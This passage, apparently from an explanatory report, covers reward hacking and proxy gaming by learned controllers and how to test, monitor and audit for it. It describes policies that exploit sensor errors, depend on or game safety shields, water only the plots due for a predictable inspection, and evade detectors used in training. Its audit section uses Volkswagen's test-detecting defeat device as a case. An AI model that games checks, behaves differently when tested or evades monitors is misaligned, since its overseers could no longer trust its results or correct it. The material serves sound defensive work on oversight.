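BCOOLER and Trane's controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and found that BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. BCOOLER kept within the constraints on sensor readings about as often as Trane's controller did. This is also their only evidence on comfort, and its strength depends on how well the constraints represent what the occupants feel.

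*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the result but describes it as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The hotel system, whose paper cites the trials, has not yet operated a valve.

### Checks that share the policy's sensors

DRLIC's fallback relies on weather data, but the check that triggers it uses the same soil probes as the policy. Suppose tree 1's soil holds 4.5 inches of water, already below the line, but its probes report 4.9. With 0.16 inch of evapotranspiration and no irrigation, the check predicts 4.75 inches for the next evening and allows the tree to go unwatered. The soil actually holds 4.37 inches that evening, 0.35 inch below the line.

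Mímir's limit can make a sensor fault worse. If a probe sticks at field capacity, the formula gives an upper limit of zero, and the check blocks any irrigation the language model proposes. In the ten-plot field, a shield that uses the one moisture sensor would fail in the same way as a hard floor.

Redundant sensors can help here, as they do against tampering, but a check can also use information that the policy's probe does not supply. For example, a check could use a weather station and the flow meters that can protect the ten-plot field to require that each valve deliver at least 70% of the estimated water loss, minus rainfall, over any ten days. That rule would still allow savings like DRLIC's.

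### Policies that work at the limit or lean on the check

When water or energy costs something, the best-scoring command is often the one that barely passes the check, which makes sensor errors matter more. Suppose a probe reads 0.3 inch too high. The soil would be too dry about 13% of the time if readings were spread evenly across the healthy range of 2.36 inches, but all the time if the controller kept the reading exactly at the stress line.

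In the field, the chiller controller BCOOLER sometimes raised the chilled water to the highest permitted temperature, 45 °F on the main supply sensor. One chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main one, so BCOOLER set that chiller to 47 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement because BCOOLER had learned to correct for a badly calibrated sensor. The correction is legitimate if the main sensor was accurate, but if it read low, the water was too warm and the 45 °F limit, measured by that same sensor, could not reveal it.

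A policy can also come to rely on its shield. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) tested several shields and learning algorithms and concluded that training with a shield always carries a risk of dependence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) likewise found that when a shield was suddenly switched off, policies had been relying on it too heavily.

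*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a shield on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pendulum. The shield improved results, and the paper describes it as a safety floor that the policy can use. In one variation on the pendulum task, however, the shield overrode the policy on 80.6% of steps, so the backup controller issued most of the commands.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested a shield that blocked risky moves in a snake game. When the shield was on during play, policies trained with and without it performed about equally. When it was off, the policy trained without it did best. Deducting 100 points for each blocked move during training did not close the gap. One possible explanation in the paper is that shielded learners were punished for moves that might lead to a crash but never experienced a crash.

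These studies show dependence, which is different from gaming the check, but a mistake in the reward could turn dependence into gaming. Ding's formula penalizes the water that the policy proposes. DRLIC's printed training procedure does not include the safety check. If a designer added it and kept the same penalty, the policy would not be penalized for water from the fallback. Suppose tree 1 will be 0.10 inch short. Proposing just enough water to bring it into the healthy range incurs a penalty of 1.04. Proposing none triggers the fallback, and if that brings the soil into the range, the penalty is zero. The policy would learn to propose nothing whenever the soil was near the line, which would improve its score without saving water.

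The designer can prevent this by penalizing the policy for all the water the valve delivers, whether the policy or the shield set the amount. That still doesn't train the policy to propose safe commands, because the shield produces the same result either way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* proposes gradually applying the shield less often during training, so that the policy learns from the consequences of its own commands. In irrigation, a designer could do this in a simulator and restore the full shield before the policy controls a real valve.

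## Testing and monitoring for proxy gaming

A policy can stay within every limit of its shield and still neglect the crop, so the designer also has to test for gaming. The tests run in this order because each step costs more, or puts more of the crop at risk, than the one before:

1. Write down outcomes that the controller never sees.
2. Search for cheap ways to raise the score.
3. Run the controller in shadow mode.
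4. Let it control a small part of the field.
5. Extend its control and keep monitoring.

### Outcomes kept from the controller

A held-out outcome measures whether the controller is achieving its purpose, and is not used in the controller's inputs, reward or training. For an orchard, the grower might choose handheld moisture readings in plots without probes, leaf temperature, trunk growth and the harvest from each plot. Because a dry plot is easy to explain away once the score looks good, she should also write down in advance what counts as failure, such as more than one plot in ten below the stress line on any inspection.

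*EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking by language models that write code, uses hidden software tests in the same way and combines them with human review, judgments by other language models and a check for edited test files. Hidden software tests usually run quickly, but trunk growth takes weeks to measure, so a grower has far fewer chances to catch a mistake.

A held-out outcome loses its value if the designer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a harmful version has a 10% chance of passing a small inspection by luck. If the designer inspects 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and she will install one that passed. She should save one outcome for a single final test.

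### Searching for cheap ways to raise the score

The search can start with crude policies written by hand, such as never watering, watering only the plots with sensors, stopping just short of the stress line, or watering just before the daily reading. The designer scores each on the reward function and on simulated held-out outcomes. If a crude policy earns more reward than good irrigation but fails on the outcomes, she has found a loophole without training a controller.

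In the ten-plot field, 1,023 valve settings leave at least one plot dry, and 511 of them score higher than watering every plot. A tester who picked settings at random would have about an even chance of finding a loophole on the first try.

Testing only for known tricks can miss new ones. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) tests AI agents in economic games against opponents that search for any strategy that increases their own profit, using only the results as feedback. These opponents exploited agents that otherwise performed well, and the paper argues that a fixed set of attacks can substantially understate the risk. For irrigation, the designer could train a policy in the simulator with a larger network and finer valve control than the grower plans to use, then inspect how it achieves its high score.

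If the search finds nothing, it may have been too weak. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants shortcuts in text games so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. A designer could test the search in a similar way by planting a shortcut in an irrigation simulator, such as a probe that reads "wet" for a day after any one-minute pulse of water. If training misses the planted shortcut, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist.

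### Shadow mode and the hotel's five levels of evidence

Shadow mode would expose the proxy gaming by the controller in the ten-plot field. While the old controller ran the valves, the log would show the new one commanding nine of them to stay closed evening after evening.

Shadow mode can't show what the new controller's commands would do to the crop. It also can't test the new controller on the dry soil those commands would create, because the old controller keeps the soil moist. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that optimising a proxy tends to lead to situations that were very unlikely under the familiar policy, and a shadow run contains only situations which that policy produces.

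Ali and colleagues distinguish five levels of evidence for their hotel controller, each of which supports a different kind of claim.

| Level | What the team does | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator comparison | Runs the policy and a comparison from the same starting points | How the policy performs in that simulator |
| Offline measures | Compares the policy with records from days kept out of training | How the policy relates to the recorded data |
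| Shadow mode | Logs commands on live data without executing them | Whether the commands are sensible |
| Active pilot | Lets the policy move real valves | What happens to comfort and energy use |
| Certification | Compares metered energy with an independent baseline | How much energy the policy saves |

One offline measure is how often the policy differs from the old system in the physically sensible direction, among cases where they differ by at least 5 percentage points. Another is the error in the policy's estimates of future reward, judged against the rewards that followed. If the average error exceeds 5 points, the team disregards every other figure that depends on those estimates.

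The shadow run on the hotel's 104 units began on 19 September 2026. The policy's commands generally moved in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.55 between room temperature and valve opening. The run also exposed two problems. The policy jumped between extreme valve positions on a type of fan-coil unit missing from its training. Fans on fan-coil units were off in 23% of the five-minute cycles, although the training records showed them always on. Neither problem has affected a guest yet, which is a good reason to run in shadow mode first.

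Ali and colleagues have not yet shown any benefit for comfort or energy use. They conclude from a separate replay of 60 days of data that the system is fit to take control, but that only an active pilot can show whether it outperforms the old one.

### A limited trial with an independent baseline

In a limited trial, the policy controls a few real valves, and the grower puts instruments in every plot involved, including plots that will have no sensor later. She also needs to compare the results with those of the old controller. Ali and colleagues plan to alternate days between the new controller and the old one, as in the BCOOLER trials. Alternating days works less well in an orchard because any water one controller withholds leaves drier soil for the other. Giving each controller its own plots, matched for soil and tree age, works better.

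A hotel can run only one control system at a time, so nobody can measure how much energy the other would have used that day. Ali and colleagues estimate the old system's energy use with a regression model fitted only to days when that system was in control. The estimate depends mostly on outdoor temperature and humidity. The daily saving is the estimate minus the metered energy use. The new controller can't influence the estimate because the model receives no information from it.

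To work out how long a pilot must run, they use a formula from ASHRAE, an American engineering society:

relative uncertainty = t × 1.26 × CV × √[(n/n′) × (1 + 2/n) ÷ m] ÷ F

- F is the saving as a fraction of energy use, and m is the number of days in the pilot.
- CV is the model's typical daily error as a share of average use, here 8.6%.
- n is the number of days of baseline data, here 365. Neighbouring days resemble each other, so these are worth only about 64 independent days, which is n′.
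- t sets the confidence level and is about 1 for 68% confidence.

For a 10% saving, the relative uncertainty falls to 50% after 27 days. A 5% saving takes 107 days, because halving the saving quadruples the time. Ali and colleagues give these as about four weeks and about four months. An uncertainty of 50% is a modest standard, since a measured saving of 10% after four weeks would mean a range of 5% to 15%, with about a one in three chance that the true saving lies outside it.

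The pilot could also take longer, because the 8.6% error is the lowest that Ali and colleagues report for test periods seven to eleven months after fitting the model. The highest, 13.1%, would extend the pilot to about nine weeks for a 10% saving and eight months for a 5% saving.

The formula also covers only random error. Over one 46-day test, the model's estimate of total energy use was within 0.07% of metered use, but over a 43-day validation period it was off by 7.85%, because the building had started using more energy in similar weather. An error of that size could create or hide most of a 10% saving, however long the pilot ran. These figures come from a different hotel, so the hotel with the shadow run needs its own baseline as well as a working meter.

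### Signs of gaming and their innocent explanations

Once the controller is operating, the grower can look for four patterns in the data that may indicate gaming. Each can also have other causes.

| Sign | How it shows in the data | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score rises while an independent outcome stalls | Weekly reward climbs, but trunk growth stays flat or slows | The crop was already healthy and the gain is a real water saving, or growth responds slowly | Growth in similar plots under the old controller |
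| Readings cluster at a threshold | Most evening readings fall within a narrow band beside the stress line | The controller is saving water by staying close to the limit | Which side of the line they are on, and readings at other times and depths |
| Commands saturate | Valves are fully open or fully closed on most evenings | A heatwave, undersized sprinklers or equipment missing from the training data | Weather, flow capacity and training records |
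| Sensed and unsensed places diverge | The probe's reading is steady while handheld readings elsewhere fall | Different soil, shade or a blocked pipe | Commands and water flow for each plot |

A cluster just above the stress line, where DRLIC kept its trees in the field trial, is weak evidence of gaming. A cluster just below the line is more suspicious. A controller trying only to save water would have no particular reason to stop there, but a loophole like the one in DRLIC's published formula would give it one.

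To interpret a gap between sensed and unsensed plots, the grower can compare the controller's watering orders, the flow meter readings and the soil moisture for each dry plot. If the controller rarely ordered water, its policy caused the dryness. If it ordered water but the flow meter registered none, a valve or pipe has failed. If the water flowed but the soil stayed dry, the cause is probably the soil or a leak beyond the meter. Only the first case can be gaming, and even then the grower must check that the dryness isn't a trade-off she asked for.

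Commands at the extremes are the hardest sign to interpret without context. The fan-coil units in the hotel's shadow run show this pattern, probably because the controller has little experience with that equipment. Gaming is unlikely because the units' reward does not penalize energy use.

### Spot checks that the controller cannot predict

Handheld readings cost time, so a grower may check only one plot a day. Suppose 2 of the 10 plots are dry and she picks a plot at random each morning. She has an 80% chance of missing both dry plots on any one day. Her chance of finding at least one within ten days is

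1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893, or about 89%.

In the original example, where nine plots are dry, she has a 90% chance of finding a dry plot on the first morning. With only one dry plot, the chance falls to 65%.

These figures assume the controller can't predict the checks. If it can, it could water the plot due for inspection and leave others dry. The table shows how this affects a field where two plots are dry at any time.

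| How the grower chooses the plot | Chance of finding a dry plot within ten days |
|---|---|
| At random each day | 89% |
| At random, but the controller can predict half of the choices | 65% |
| In a fixed order, which the controller does not use | 100% |
| In a fixed order, which the controller can predict | 0% |
| Always from five plots near the road, which the controller keeps wet | 0% |

In the second row, the daily chance of finding a dry plot falls from 20% to 10%, so the chance of finding one within ten days is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Checking plots in a fixed order is the best way to find a broken valve, because it covers every plot in ten days, but the worst way to catch a controller that has learned the order. Regulators also measure vehicle emissions outside the official test, because a controller can game a predictable test.

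To exploit the checks, a controller needs a clue to when or where a check will happen and an incentive to use it. The clue could be the day of the week, which many controllers receive as an input. The incentive exists if the results affect the reward, or if the designer keeps versions that pass and discards those that fail. The grower can remove the clue by choosing which plot to check after the night's watering has finished, using a random number that the controller can't access. She can reduce the incentive by keeping the results out of training.

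She can also check the soil midway between drippers. It recovers slowly from a shortage, so this could reveal several days of underwatering even if the controller watered the plot the night before.

### How well automatic detectors identify gaming

Pan and colleagues tested whether software detectors could identify harmful policies without access to the true reward. Each detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable. At intervals during a simulated run of the unknown policy, the detector measures how differently the two policies would act in the situation reached. It then summarises these differences by their average or range.

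Each result is an AUROC score, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful policy a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger both measure the difference between probability distributions.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Harmful policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
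| Motorway merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway merge, speed counts only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway merge, speed replaces journey time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Road bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost missing | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The best detector varied by task, and a designer who doesn't know which policies are harmful can't tell which detector to trust. The samples were also small. In the bottleneck task, nine harmful and three acceptable policies form only 27 pairs, so a score of 88.9% means the detector ranked 24 pairs correctly. Pan and colleagues left out policies they couldn't clearly label, which probably made detection easier.

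These detectors measure how different a policy is, not how harmful it is, so a much better policy could also trigger them. They can miss harm that builds up slowly, as when a policy waters slightly too little every evening.

Pan and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to evade a detector used in its training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes an adversarial tension in monitoring models while they train. As with the spot checks, keeping at least one detector out of training is safer.

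More recent work reports better results, partly because it assumes more information. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combined six detectors and tested them in 15 environments, including games and simulated walking robots. On 2,156 training episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the alarms were correct, and the system caught 81.7% of the episodes with gaming. However, removing either of the two detectors that compare the proxy with the true objective reduced performance more than removing any of the other four, and a grower who could measure the true objective often enough for that comparison would have little need for the proxy.

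The share of correct alarms also depends on how common gaming is. Experts found it in 21.3% of the labelled episodes, which implies that the detectors raised false alarms in about 6% of the others. If gaming occurred on only 1% of a working controller's days and the detectors were equally accurate, about one alarm in eight would be correct. Shihab and colleagues caution that simulations may overstate the detectors' performance and that agents may learn to evade detection.

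### What fault detectors add

Searches up to October 2026 found no test of gaming detectors on a working irrigation or building controller. The closest recent work is on detecting faults in simulated control tasks. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) introduced nine kinds of fault into a simulated moon lander and compared eight detectors. The best detector for each fault had an AUROC of 0.999 for sensor noise and 0.919 for a stuck actuator, but only 0.697 for delayed readings and 0.636 for a fault triggered only by one particular command from the controller.

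The last result is the most relevant to gaming, because a controller that exploits a sensor error produces the error through its own commands, and each reading may look normal. Delayed readings are hard to detect for a similar reason, since each was correct a moment earlier.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew's later study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compared 15 detectors on six tasks. The best had an average AUROC of 0.958, but only across the four faults that the team could scale reliably in every task, which excludes delayed readings and the fault tied to one command. The team recommends a simpler detector that predicts the next state from the present state and command, then measures how unlikely the actual result was. At medium fault severity, averaging the main detector's score over 20 steps instead of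 using single steps raised its AUROC by 0.040, more than any other component the team measured. This supports adding up small discrepancies in a water balance over time.

The study also shows how easily a monitor can raise a false alarm. When Mittag and colleagues compared later parts of a run with earlier parts, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find faults in fault-free runs because the scores drifted naturally over time. They corrected for this by comparing each moment with the same moment in a fault-free run. Likewise, a grower should compare a plot's August readings with August readings from similar plots, not with its own June readings.

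Physical knowledge can help detect manipulation when every reading looks normal. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, note that detectors trained only on normal data miss manipulations that keep each signal within its usual range. In their system, a language model writes checks based on physical relationships, such as whether the water in a tank matches what flowed in and out. When the checks were not tested against operating data, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problems caught, fell by up to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

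*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on electricity grids, notes that coordinated false data can pass even physical checks. It also describes active defences, which deliberately change the system or its inputs to expose false data. A grower could try this by giving tree 1 an extra inch of water on a randomly chosen night. By Ding's soil formula, the tree's probe should read about 0.29 inch higher the next evening than it otherwise would. A probe in a small patch that is already soaked might barely respond, which would give the grower a reason to dig beside it.

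## Auditing a controller that someone else built

Unlike a designer who wants to find the faults in her own controller, an auditor, regulator or buyer may have to judge one whose maker would prefer to keep its faults hidden. In most of the cases below, people chose to game the target. These cases therefore show how a measured target can fail in deployed systems, but they don't show that a machine discovered how to defeat it.

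### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

US regulators approve a car model based partly on a laboratory test. The car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure the pollutants in its exhaust, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs. The purpose is clean air where people drive, and the proxy is the NOx emitted per kilometre on the rollers.

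Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the US, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that could detect when a car was being tested on rollers rather than driven on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The notice, as quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the signals the software used: steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time, and barometric pressure. During a test on rollers, the steering wheel hardly moves while the wheels turn, and the car's speed follows a published schedule.

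When the signals matched a test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. The notice calls this setting the "dyno calibration", after the dynamometer, the set of rollers. The rest of the time, the software used a "road calibration" that made the controls less effective. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in this setting, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times.

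Running the emissions controls at full strength uses more fuel or urea. Some of the cars had a lean NOx trap, a catalyst that stores NOx and needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clear it. Others injected a urea solution into the exhaust from a tank that needs refilling. On the road, no official measurement penalised a car for saving fuel or urea by emitting more NOx. The ten-plot controller has the same kind of incentive, but at Volkswagen it was people who acted on it. According to a timeline in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), the company's own inquiry reported that the decision to cheat was more than a decade old.

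### Three cars on the road

The measurements that exposed the software came from a study meant to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run with low NOx emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, expected to find good examples in the US and hired a team at West Virginia University to test cars there. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team put portable instruments in three cars in 2013 and drove them on Californian highways, in city traffic and up and down a mountain road. The report doesn't name the cars, but the team's later slides do. Two were Volkswagens, which California's regulator also tested on rollers.

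The table gives average NOx as a multiple of the US limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Test | VW Jetta (NOx trap) | VW Passat (urea) | BMW (urea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory cycle | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |
| Highway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Los Angeles streets | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| San Diego streets | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| San Francisco streets | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

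On the mountain road the Jetta emitted 68 times as much NOx per kilometre as it had on the rollers.

Thompson and colleagues had evidence against most of the innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and all had covered less than 15,000 miles, so worn catalysts were unlikely. The road tests began with warm engines, which emit less NOx than cold ones. In a side-by-side test, the portable instrument gave a figure for the Passat about 19% lower than the laboratory's equipment did, so it was not reading too high. The cars also periodically burn soot out of their particle filters, which raises NOx. A highway run with such a burn emitted nearly twice as much as one without, but the run without it still emitted between nine and ten times the limit.

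The report does not accuse anyone. It suggests that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might inject less urea so that owners could refill the tank less often. It also warns against generalising from three vehicles. This caution was reasonable because the BMW stayed near the limit on most routes but exceeded it almost tenfold on the mountain road. A gap between test and road results is a reason to investigate, but showing that somebody designed it takes more evidence. Volkswagen's engineers supplied that evidence on 3 September 2015, more than two years after the road tests, when they admitted the defeat device to California's regulator. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

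The problem went beyond one company. ICCT (2014) combined the three cars with others tested in Europe, covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips in all. Their average NOx emissions on the road were about seven times the European limit. From 2017 the EU required new models to pass an on-road test with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test. At first it let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

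### What the law counts as a defeat device

US rules define a defeat device by its effect, as a part of the emission control system, including software, that makes the system less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. A part is exempt if the official test already covers those conditions, if the part protects the vehicle from damage or accident, or if it does no more than starting the engine requires.

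The EU definition of a defeat device is similar. It covers any design element that senses temperature, speed or another parameter to change how the emission controls work and makes them less effective in normal use. One Essex Court's *Landmark judgment in diesel emissions litigation* (2026) places the definition in Article 3(10) of Regulation 715/2007 and the ban in Article 5(2). The ban has exceptions for protecting the engine, for starting it and for conditions that the test covers.

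Manufacturers have relied mostly on the exception for engine protection. Many diesel engines send some exhaust back into the cylinders, which lowers the combustion temperature and so the NOx. In cold air this can leave deposits, and manufacturers wrote software that recirculates less exhaust in cold weather. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the exception covers a defeat device only if it prevents sudden damage that would endanger people in the car, not gradual clogging and wear. In 2022 it considered Volkswagen software that kept recirculation at full strength only between 15 and 33 °C. The court held that a device that has to operate for most of the year in ordinary European driving cannot use the exception.

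On 10 July 2026, in a case with about 1.6 million claimants, the High Court in London took a narrower view of what counts as a defeat device. Lady Justice Cockerill wrote that the EU regulation defines the term "less than helpfully" (Cockerill, 2026). She required claimants to prove an intentional or impermissible purpose of making the car behave differently when it detects the test (Mondaq, *Dieselgate England*, 2026). On this reading, software that weakens the emissions controls every cold morning, whether or not anyone is testing, can be lawful.

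The trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. Cockerill found prohibited devices in some Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars and none in the others. The Mercedes device acted on the engine coolant's temperature. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports her view that the device did not make the emission controls less effective. A device can therefore fail a test based on purpose despite doing little harm, or pass it despite doing a lot.

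Under a broader definition, most of the sample cars would have contained unlawful devices, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain*. Air Quality News' *Set back for Mums for Lungs in dieselgate battle* quotes the judge as writing that "most of the allegations would still fail". Both can be true because the claimants made several allegations about a car. If 20 cars faced five allegations each (an invented number) and one succeeded against each of 12 cars, 88 of the 100 allegations would fail, but 60% of the cars would contain unlawful devices.

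The ruling may not be final. On 8 October 2026 the High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026), but their lawyers say they will ask the Court of Appeal directly (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). The High Court has yet to decide damages, and Mercedes argues that its customers lost nothing (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

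A grower who buys a controller faces the same choice of definition when she writes the contract. Suppose the controller waters less on hot afternoons and the supplier explains that this protects the pump. If the contract forbids only software that recognises inspections, she has to prove what the supplier intended. She could instead forbid any loss of watering in normal summer weather, apart from a short list of exceptions, and then soil measurements would be enough to show a breach. Some suppliers who meant no harm would also breach this version, so she needs to choose the exceptions carefully.

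### A refrigerator and an air monitor

Even a simple controller can recognise a test. In 2010 the Australian consumer organisation Choice reported that two LG refrigerator models switched to an energy-saving mode when they sensed room conditions like those of the official energy test. Home kitchens seldom match those conditions, so the energy label described a mode that most owners would rarely get. LG agreed to compensate owners.

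In early 2016, local environmental officials in Xi'an, a city in north-west China, repeatedly stuffed cotton yarn into the air intake of a monitoring station in the national network. The yarn caught particles before they reached the instrument, which lowered the reading without reducing the pollution. One official had kept a key when the station moved to a new site and had memorised the password of its computer. A court convicted the officials in 2017 of damaging a computer information system, and China's Supreme People's Court later published the prosecution as Guiding Case 104.

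This was sensor tampering, which learning agents have also discovered on their own in simulation. The refrigerator and the Volkswagens instead changed their own behaviour while being measured, and left the instruments alone. An auditor needs a different defence against each. A second instrument beside the blocked monitor would have exposed the yarn, but extra instruments in Volkswagen's test laboratory would only have confirmed the good result.

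### What a certificate for an irrigation controller covers

Most buyers rely on a certificate instead of running their own tests. WaterSense is EPA's label for products that save water, and *Soil Moisture-Based Irrigation Controller Final Test Report* (Dukes, 2019) describes a trial of a draft laboratory test for controllers that use a soil probe to allow or block watering.

Dukes mixed two artificial soils from sand, silica flour and clay, and wetted them to three levels with either fresh or salty water. Each sealed container held three probes of the same brand. He recorded the readings at which each controller allowed irrigation and those at which it blocked it, then calculated how far the three disagreed:

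relative average deviation = average distance of the three readings from their mean ÷ their mean

The figure ranged from 0.5% to 10.9% across the brands he could test, and averaged 3.1%. Dukes concludes that these controllers are likely to give repeatable results under similar conditions. This is useful to a buyer because a controller with inconsistent results would be no good in any field.

A low deviation does not show that the readings are accurate. If the soil holds 25% water and three probes read 24, 25 and 26, their deviation is 2.7%. If all three read 10 points too high, at 34, 35 and 36, the deviation falls to 1.9%, so the faulty set scores better. Dukes also checked whether the readings followed a straight line as the soil dried, and for most combinations they closely did. A constant error of 10 points would not change that result.

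The containers held no plants to draw water from the soil, and their lids stopped evaporation. A buyer therefore learns nothing about where to bury the probe, which made a large difference in the Spanish apple orchard. More importantly for gaming, the controller's decisions never changed the soil that its probe was measuring. In a sealed container, the ten-plot controller would have nothing to neglect, and its one probe could pass with an excellent figure.

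One of the four brands never blocked irrigation at any moisture level. Dukes attributes this to a mismatch between the brand's algorithm and the test, and expects a small change in the procedure to fix it. A controller that learns from weather forecasts and past seasons would suit such a test even less, because its response depends on much more than the moisture in one pot of soil.

### Audit rules and what they cost

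An auditor should vary the test conditions. California's laboratory ran the Passat on rollers with three different speed patterns, and in runs without a soot burn it met the US limit on all of them. On the road it failed on every route, so changing the speed pattern alone was not enough to reveal the problem. Carder and colleagues suggest road tests, a wider range of temperatures and altitudes, and "surprise" cycles that regulators change from time to time. EPA announced on 25 September 2015 that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. On 2 November, California's regulator sent Volkswagen a letter about such screening (CARB, 2015), and EPA issued its second notice, about the 3.0-litre engines.

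Results are harder to compare when tests vary. The Jetta's result on the mountain road was about two and a half times its result on the highway, so one of two identical cars could appear much worse than the other if they were tested on different routes. An auditor has to repeat tests or allow a margin, and a margin can let small-scale gaming go undetected. Under the EU's first on-road limit, a car could emit twice the laboratory limit on the road and still pass. Results from unpredictable orchard inspections are also harder to compare, because one visit may follow rain and another a heatwave.

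Measuring the outcome directly need not be expensive. West Virginia University proposed a budget of $193,662 and received about $69,387 to study three cars, or some $23,000 a car, in a case that ended with penalties in the billions. Delay was the larger problem, because Volkswagen went on selling the cars during the two years between the road tests and its admission. An orchard's outcomes also take time to appear, and a buyer may have to pay for the controller before she can measure them. She can reduce that risk by holding back part of the price until after the first harvest.

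Inspecting the control logic can reveal why a controller behaves as it does, which outside measurements cannot. Inspection matters most where the law or the contract depends on purpose, and in those cases it can be very expensive. The London trial needed 10,000 pages of expert reports for 20 sample vehicles, according to Mondaq. Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win* reports that the carmakers then asked for more than £120 million in interim costs, though that sum covers far more than reading software. Secrecy adds to the expense. Duane Morris' *English court gives green light for public to access unredacted pleadings* describes a separate dispute over whether the public could see the values that manufacturers use to regulate their emission controls. The judge found "no proper justification" for keeping them hidden.

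A neural network has no readable line of code that refers to a test, but the auditor can feed it pairs of situations that differ in one respect, such as two equally dry evenings of which only one comes before an inspection, and check whether the commands differ. This works well when she can guess which signal changes the network's behavior. If she can't, trying every combination of four signals with ten values each takes 10,000 runs, and software like Volkswagen's requires many more because it also depends on how the signals change over time. She must also confirm that the version she examined is the one that runs the valves, and repeat the audit after each update, which means every day for a policy that retrains nightly, like the hotel controller.

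The last rule is that the operator should have no access to the instruments used to check the controller. The Xi'an officials were responsible for the air quality that the station measured, and one of them could unlock its door. In an orchard, the supplier should have no access to the handheld meter, the reference probes or the file that stores their readings. If the supplier's pay depends on those readings, he shouldn't choose the measurement sites either. The grower then has to pay somebody else to maintain the instruments and make the visits. Repairs will also take longer, because the supplier's technician can't fix a broken probe even when he is already on the farm.
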